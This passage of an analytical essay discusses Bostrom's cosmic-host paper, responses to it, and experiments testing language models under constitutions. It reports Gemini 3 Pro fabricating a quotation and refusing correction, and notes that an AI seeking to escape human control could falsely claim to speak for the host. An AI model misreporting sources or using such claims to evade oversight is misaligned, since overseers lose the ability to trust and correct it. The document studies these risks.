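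Bostrom thinks it is very shaky to infer that the host would find it fair for us to add one more AI from the same distribution as its members. The inference supposes that the host consists entirely of superintelligences built by civilisations like ours, and that between them they already have every goal we might give to ours. But the host may have other kinds of members, and its norms may not reflect the average member's wishes. Members may also gain nothing from a new AI whose goals sound like their own. If every superintelligence wants high reward for itself, a new one that wants the same does nothing for the others, who would prefer one that wanted *them* to get high reward.

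Bostrom suspects that the host would care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about its particular goals. An AI is likely to be more cooperative if its goals are resource-satiable, as human goals appear to be. He says we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

If value is proportional to the number of galaxies, the options are tied, because the gamble is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1. If value grows with the square root of the number of galaxies, they compare as follows:

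- One galaxy for certain: √1 = 1
- A 1% chance of a hundred: 0.01 × √100 = 0.1

The certain galaxy is now ten times as good as the gamble, which would be worth taking only if the chance of winning were above 10%. Some goals are even more satiable. If one galaxy met a goal completely, the other 99 would add nothing, and the gamble would be worth only 0.01.

Agents with satiable goals are easier to live with because they have less reason to fight. For example, a new AI might have to choose between accepting half of a hundred galaxies and fighting an older civilisation for all of them. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies, the AI does better by fighting whenever its chance of winning is above 50%, assuming war destroys nothing. If value grows with the square root of that number, it needs a chance above √50/√100, or about 71%. An AI that needs only one galaxy has no reason to fight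 if it is sure of getting its half.

Satiable goals don't guarantee safety. *Superintelligence* warned that an AI with the goal of making only a million paperclips might still acquire ever more resources to make sure it had counted them correctly.

Bostrom thinks the host may want us to solve alignment if misaligned AIs tend to have resource-hungry goals, particularly if those goals compete. But if nearly all misaligned AIs share the same goal, and most of the host's members are misaligned AIs themselves, those members may prefer that we fail, because our AI would join them in pursuing that goal.

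The cosmic host might also accept an AI that does nothing for humans. Bostrom says it could be technically easier to give an AI a highly satiable goal than to align it fully with human wishes. Such an AI might take the Solar System from humans but leave every other civilisation in peace.

### The book and the paper compared

| | *Superintelligence* (2014) | The 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests count | Mainly humanity's; whether to include extraterrestrials is left open | Humanity's and the host's |
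| Who sets the values | The builders choose a procedure, preferably based on humanity's idealised wishes | The builders aim for an AI that respects norms they did not choose |
| What counts as failure | An AI that destroys what humans value | Also an AI that flouts cosmic norms, or never building superintelligence |
| Other superintelligences | A possible source of help for humans | Members of a community whose norms we should respect |
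| Attitude to the cosmos | An endowment to use as well as possible | A place that others may already govern, which calls for humility |
| Delay | Gives time to solve the control problem | May be bad if it risks superintelligence never arriving |

Other superintelligences play a very different role in the two works. In the book's Hail Mary approach, Bostrom wanted our AI to consult them mainly because this might secure some benefit for humans if alignment failed. In the 2024 paper, he thinks we may owe them deference even when we lose something by it. He had already suggested in 2014 that there might be contractarian reasons to share influence with them, but only in a side remark about a backup plan.

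The two works also differ on who decides what humanity may keep. In 2014, Bostrom was willing to devote almost all of the accessible universe to a moral ideal and reserve the Milky Way for us. The paper might permit a similar division, since citizens may have resources for their own purposes. But the host's norms would determine the size of our share, and we can't tell whether they would allow us a galaxy or only a planet.

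As a result, an AI could meet one standard and fail the other. An AI that carried out humanity's wishes perfectly would be a bad cosmic citizen if humanity wanted to take everything within reach. It's also possible that an AI could kill us all and still cooperate with the rest of the cosmos. Bostrom doesn't suggest that killing us would be acceptable, and cosmic norms may well forbid it, but his argument doesn't guarantee that they do.

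The paper is closest to Bostrom's earlier work in its deference to better judges. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. But because it might become unstoppable, he considered it crucial that its designers give it human-friendly motivations. Coherent extrapolated volition combines these ideas by having a superintelligence work out what humans would want if they were wiser. The paper concedes more, because it extends this deference from wiser versions of ourselves to beings whose wishes may have nothing to do with ours.

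As *Superintelligence 27* notes, *Superintelligence* already recognised in 2014 that people alive today have an interest in avoiding delay, because advanced technology might save them from dying. The paper adds that the host may also have an interest in our not waiting so long that we never build superintelligence.

### Whether Bostrom has changed his mind

Some readers think Bostrom's views on AI have shifted. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, reported that some of Bostrom's ideas were changing as human-level AI approached. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) called his next paper on superintelligence "a striking evolution in his thinking". Häggström, the critic of the Milky Way compromise, read the same paper as an argument for accelerationism, which Häggström finds abhorrent under present circumstances.

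In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who are already alive. His argument there doesn't rely on a cosmic host, and he sets aside "arcane" matters such as aliens, simulations and trade between superintelligences. He calls these matters "relevant and important" but says that including them from the start would obscure some simpler points.

His simplest model assumes that people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

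(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. This compares launching now with never launching. A fuller model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. If future years count as much as present ones, they should launch once the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after superintelligence, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the death rates are 1/40 and 1/1400 and the risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. Under the model, people starting from a 50% risk should wait about nine years and then launch, even though the launch would still have almost a one in five chance of killing everyone.

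The two papers treat time differently. A host might hardly notice a century's delay, but nearly everyone alive today would die before it ended. Both papers still allow for a short pause late in development. Bostrom summarises his 2026 advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should often reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment. According to Shortform's *#2525*, he made a similar suggestion on the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* but doubted that competitors would agree to slow down.

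Neither "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" (2024) nor *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives Bostrom's overall view. He closes the first by saying that it doesn't try to cover everything relevant to an all-things-considered assessment, and he gives a similar warning in the introduction to the second. On his website, he explains that many of his papers trace what follows from particular assumptions, and that his actual views are "far more nuanced, complex, and tentative." Two of his papers may therefore reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions, rather than because he changed his mind.

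Bostrom's interviews are more informative about his overall view. In August 2025, he described relating to a cosmic host as a fourth challenge, alongside technical alignment, governance and digital minds. He also still regrets the lack of preparation since *Superintelligence*, writing that people mostly spent the time "on the couch munching potato chips."

This suggests that Bostrom still believes AI is dangerous but has added to his account of what builders must get right. The addition matters if the challenges conflict. For example, builders might have to choose between an AI loyal to humanity and one that would sacrifice human interests for the cosmic host, and they couldn't decide from a list of four challenges.

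### Acting on unknown norms

Bostrom's call for humility gives builders little guidance while the cosmic host's norms are unknown. Two developers could accept his whole argument, yet one might hurry to build superintelligence because the host wants it, while the other might wait until researchers know how to make it a good citizen.

Builders can already follow some of his advice by trying to make an AI that is cooperative, lawful and satisfied with limited resources. However, people who wanted to survive alongside a superintelligence would want it to have these qualities anyway. The host makes a practical difference mainly when its wishes conflict with ours, and then we would need to know what it wants.

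One proposal is to give cosmic norms a small weight at first and increase it as evidence accumulates about whether they exist and what they require. The weighting could follow the parliamentary model of moral uncertainty, which Bostrom helped develop. In this model, each moral view gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. If the cosmic host had 2% of the seats, its delegates could not impose much, but they might win concessions that matter little to the other delegates, such as leaving some distant galaxies unsettled until we know more.

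A parliament also prevents large stakes from deciding everything. Suppose an action would harm humanity by 1 unit of value and might benefit the host by a million. If we gave that benefit a 2% probability and compared expected values, the host's side would win by 20,000 to 1. In a parliament, the host's delegates would still have only 2% of the seats.

The builders would have to decide what evidence could increase the host's share. The discovery of an alien civilisation might reasonably count. It is less clear what to do if a superintelligence claims to have worked out what the host wants, because people may be unable to check its reasoning, and an AI trying to escape human control would have a motive to make the same claim.

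## How commentators received the paper and tested its idea on language models

Few people have responded publicly to "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host", and those who have mostly wrote on personal websites, in online magazines or on forums. The paper's outline form may have discouraged others from responding. Bostrom thanks 16 people for comments before publication, including the philosophers Will MacAskill and Joseph Carlsmith, Will Aldred, who had written on evidential cooperation, and Milan Ćirković, who had written on dormant civilisations. He doesn't say what any of them objected to.

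### Religious and transhumanist readings

Lincoln Cannon, a founding member of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, responded in December 2024 with *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation*. Transhumanists want people to use technology to go far beyond their present abilities. Cannon restates Bostrom's conclusions with "God" in place of "cosmic host". He thinks God is one or more natural beings, and finds Bostrom more generous to theism than he is himself because Bostrom allows for supernatural members of the host. Cannon describes himself as devoutly religious and Bostrom as "not remotely religious".

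Cannon sees the paper as support for his New God Argument, which he and Joseph West first formulated in 2008. Cannon (2026), in *New God Argument Version 4.0*, gives the current version. It makes three assumptions about our future:

- **Courage:** our civilisation probably won't go extinct before it becomes superhuman.
- **Decentralisation:** as a superhuman civilisation, we will probably spread power out instead of concentrating it.
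- **Fecundity:** we will probably create many worlds that emulate our evolutionary history.

Cannon infers from courage and fecundity that a superhuman civilisation probably created our world, using a generalised form of Bostrom's simulation argument. He also argues that superhuman civilisations that spread power out must cooperate so closely that their behaviour is practically indistinguishable from compassion, and concludes that superhuman civilisations are probably more compassionate than we are. Cannon means to show that anyone who trusts in a superhuman future should also trust that something like God exists. He says this doesn't prove God exists.

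Optimism about our own future isn't enough to infer that our world has a creator, because the inference also depends on whether civilisations share the same fate. Suppose there is a 60% chance that civilisations like ours become superhuman, and a 60% chance that they then create many worlds. If all such civilisations share the same fate, the chance that they do both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the chance that somebody created our world is also about 36%, even though each assumption is more likely than not. But if civilisations have different fates, and 36% of them create many worlds, then ours is almost certainly a created one.

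The inference to compassion has a larger gap. In *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation*, Cannon says an intelligence tends to cooperate with others when their power is close to its own. This may explain why superhuman civilisations would treat each other well, but not why they would treat us well, since our power is nowhere near theirs.

Cannon has revised this part of the argument more than any other, and one of his early versions deals with the gap better. In it, he argues that any advanced civilisation within reach could probably have stopped our progress, so our progress is evidence that such civilisations are benevolent. That would be good evidence if we knew one was within reach, but our progress is just as easy to explain if none is, and Bostrom thinks the observable universe may well contain no other civilisation.

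In another early version, a civilisation that creates worlds will treat its creations at least as well as it expects its own creator to treat it. This resembles evidential cooperation, because simulators who might be simulated themselves could take their own kindness as evidence that their simulators are kind. Both ideas are open to doubt about whether such different agents' choices are correlated at all.

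Bostrom's paper supports less of the New God Argument than Cannon suggests. A deity is only one of Bostrom's routes to a host, and several of the others involve no creator. For illustration, suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody created our world, and a 90% chance that advanced civilisations exist elsewhere if nobody did. The probability of a host is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93

but the probability of a creator is still only 0.3. Cannon also says that Bostrom's superhuman intelligence exists "immanently", meaning that it is present in our world. That fits a simulator and many gods, but it doesn't fit a civilisation too far away ever to reach us.

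Cannon and Bostrom agree more closely about why a powerful being might limit its own control. Cannon compares Bostrom's suggestion that the host may choose not to control everything with the Mormon teaching that God gave up power over our world so that people could make their own choices and learn to become like God. Bostrom also draws on theology here, but only to show that such restraint is possible, and that possibility doesn't make a god's existence any more likely.

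Another religious response reaches almost the opposite view of AI. In AI and Faith's *Superintelligence and the Cosmic Host*, the Bahá'í writer David Dumaresq uses "cosmic host" for angels and for divine messengers such as Moses, Buddha, Jesus and Bahá'u'lláh. He thinks a superintelligence could outthink us but would have no soul and could never be a source of spiritual authority. He cites Bostrom's paper only in a note and doesn't discuss its argument, but if he is right, Bostrom is wrong to expect a superintelligence to be better than people at discovering the highest norms. Dumaresq's case rests on his faith and on the claim that machines can only reflect human knowledge. That claim is hard to maintain now that AI systems prove theorems nobody had proved before, though such proofs don't show that a machine can have spiritual insight.

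Cannon presented his essay on 14 December 2024 at the Terasem Colloquium, an event about AI and consciousness. Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* (2024), by one of the event's organisers, agrees with him that the host is God under another name. The article also concludes that Bostrom is warming to building superintelligence fast, and suggests that this could influence AI policy because his earlier work encouraged caution.

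This has some basis, since Bostrom writes that the host "might favor a short timeline". But he is mainly concerned with delays that could prevent superintelligence altogether, and says that otherwise the host may prefer that we solve alignment first. Bostrom had introduced the cosmic host two years before his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), but Mindplex also takes the idea to be a new phase of his research, because the book mentions it only once.

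Bostrom lists superintelligences that we build in the future as one possible kind of host. The Mindplex article adds its own suggestion that they could act on the present through loops in time. That would explain how a host that doesn't exist yet could have norms for us now, but it requires influence on the past, which nobody has ever observed.

### The constitution experiments

In 2026, a researcher who posts as ukc10014 and doubts several of the paper's premises tested its idea on language models. The project, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, examined whether models would favour a cosmic host's wishes when instructed to take the host seriously.

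The instructions were a constitution, a document that sets out how an AI should behave. The researcher began with 37 clauses modelled on an early constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Language models then played six delegates: a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower of Japan's Kyoto School of philosophy, and an advocate for the cosmic host. Each delegate proposed amendments to every clause, and another model combined the proposals into a single document. The researcher made one version that gave 10% credence to the host and its norms, and another that gave 90%.

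Language models also wrote 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, the model under test had to choose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and doing what the host would want. In "Empathy Engine", for example, doing what the host would want meant keeping a machine running while trillions of simulated beings suffered. The models answered both with and without a constitution in their prompt, mostly three times for each scenario.

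Without a constitution, the models rarely chose the host. Claude Opus 4.6 chose human welfare 53% of the time, reducing suffering 40% and the host 7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 mostly chose reducing suffering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host most often of these three, at 18%.

The 90% constitution raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of first choices for the host to 35%, but it still ranked the host's option last in 53% of its answers. The 10% constitution lowered that share by 15 points. Under the 90% version, Claude Opus 4.6's share moved by only 3 points, or about three answers out of 90. The older Claude Opus 4.5 chose human welfare 18 points less often, but most of those answers shifted to reducing suffering, and the host gained only 4 points.

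These changes might have come from the constitution's reasoning about cooperation, or from its mentions of aliens and simulations, which could have prompted answers that fit the cosmic theme. To separate the two explanations, the researcher wrote another constitution that left out aliens, simulations and human welfare but kept the idea that an agent should choose as if setting a policy for all agents who reason similarly. The table shows the change in how often each model chose the host, in percentage points, compared with no constitution.

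| Model | 90% constitution | Decision theory only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 | +25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 | +26 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 | +20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3 | +6 |

All four models chose the host more often under the decision-theory constitution, which didn't mention anything cosmic. This counts against the idea that the vocabulary alone caused the change. But the decision-theory version also left out a rule in the 90% constitution that gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering. That rule mattered in "Empathy Engine", where several models that had sided with the host without a constitution switched to preventing suffering under the 90% version. The decision-theory version may have had a larger effect partly because it gave the models fewer reasons to choose something else.

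The researcher also tested the models with questions about Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already acted on its forecast of your choice. Evidential and causal decision theory recommend different choices. Under the 90% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points towards the evidential view, compared with 12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 for GPT-5.1. This fits the idea that Gemini was following the reasoning, but a model that was only following instructions could give the same answers if its constitution recommended evidential cooperation. OLMo's answers moved towards the causal view even though it chose the host more often, so its choices probably didn't come from evidential reasoning.

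Another result casts doubt on whether Gemini 3 Pro was reading carefully. In two panel discussions under the 10% constitution, it made up wording that implied a 90% credence and attributed it to the document. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 corrected it with quotations, but in one of the discussions it never accepted the correction and accused them of hallucinating.

The researcher calls the work exploratory. There were few runs, models wrote both the scenarios and the constitutions, and a prompt may not override what a model learned in training. A stronger test would use a constitution of the same length and structure but with subtly scrambled reasoning. If Gemini chose the host just as often under the scrambled version, the original's reasoning couldn't explain its answers. The *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* project has also begun to search Qwen3-32B for internal activity that distinguishes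 evidential from causal reasoning. If amplifying that activity made a model choose the host more often, that would be better evidence than the model's written answers.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in these tests, and the results can date quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the host less often and human welfare more often than Gemini 3 Pro did, both with no constitution and with the 90% constitution.

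Tests like these can show how a particular model responds to particular instructions. Even if every model had chosen the host every time, that would not be evidence that a host exists, because the models' only information about distant civilisations comes from what people have written.

The results are slightly more relevant to Bostrom's suggestion that advanced minds may come to share values. Models from three companies favoured different things, although they had presumably learned from much of the same human writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was closer to the others than its predecessor was, but similar safety training could explain that even if none of them had discovered a universal norm.

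### Objections from the models' debates

The researcher also had copies of the same model discuss Bostrom's paper with each other. They were better at criticising it than defending it. One copy of Claude Opus 4.1 was instructed to be slightly sympathetic to the cosmic host, but it had abandoned that position by about the 24th turn. Training may have made the model wary of deferring to outside authorities, so its change of position isn't evidence that the other side was right. The objections raised in the discussions can still be judged on their merits.

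Claude Opus 4.1 objected that appealing to the cosmic host is a way to avoid politics. People disagree about what superintelligence is for and who should control it, and an appeal to the host can hide those choices. Bostrom has a partial answer. He says cosmic norms may apply to the path we take as well as the outcome, so the host might care whether the builders made their decisions fairly. But he doesn't say who should interpret the host's wishes, and a company could present its own preferences as deference to the host.

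The same model generated the argument that simulators and aliens would call for different kinds of deference. Under this argument, if we learned that we were in a simulation, we would still have to work out for ourselves what our values meant there, and couldn't just adopt the simulators' values. Bostrom distinguishes the two cases in part, noting that a simulator would have continuous access to our world and could choose when it ends, but he doesn't say how our duties would differ. His example of the family farm suggests that he could accept the argument, since parents who want their child to choose freely may not want a child who only asks what they would prefer.

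Gemini 3 Pro warned that somebody could falsely claim to speak for the host. Bostrom doesn't discuss this danger, and such a claim would be especially hard to check if it came from a superintelligence. Claude Opus 4.6 made the related complaint that the 90% constitution asks an AI to do a job that people cannot check. Bostrom describes a good citizen as modest and lawful, so we should be suspicious if the host's supposed message is that one company must take over the world. This is only a rough test, because a patient deceiver could avoid suspicion by starting with a smaller request.

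When Gemini 3 Pro had the whole paper in its prompt instead of a summary, it also raised the possibility that a being able to predict our choices might blackmail us by threatening to simulate terrible suffering unless we obey. The model connected this with Bostrom's remark that game theory may be morally suspect. Bostrom says that good cosmic citizens avoid methods that cosmic norms disfavour, but this protects us only if the norms forbid such threats and the blackmailer respects them. A better defence might be to build an AI that predictably ignores threats, since there would be little point in threatening it.

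Gemini 3 Pro objected that Bostrom's proposal bets humanity's future on the universe being "a polite society". If civilisations survive by hiding and striking first, an AI that expects cooperation might announce itself and get us all killed. But Bostrom allows for conflict within the host and doesn't say that a good citizen must broadcast its location, and cooperation based on predicting one another requires no signal. Two copies of Gemini debated the question and never agreed. One argued that humanity should be visible, like a lighthouse, and the other that it should be inconspicuous, like moss. Staying inconspicuous seems safer while we know so little, because a civilisation can reveal itself later but may not be able to hide again once others have found it.
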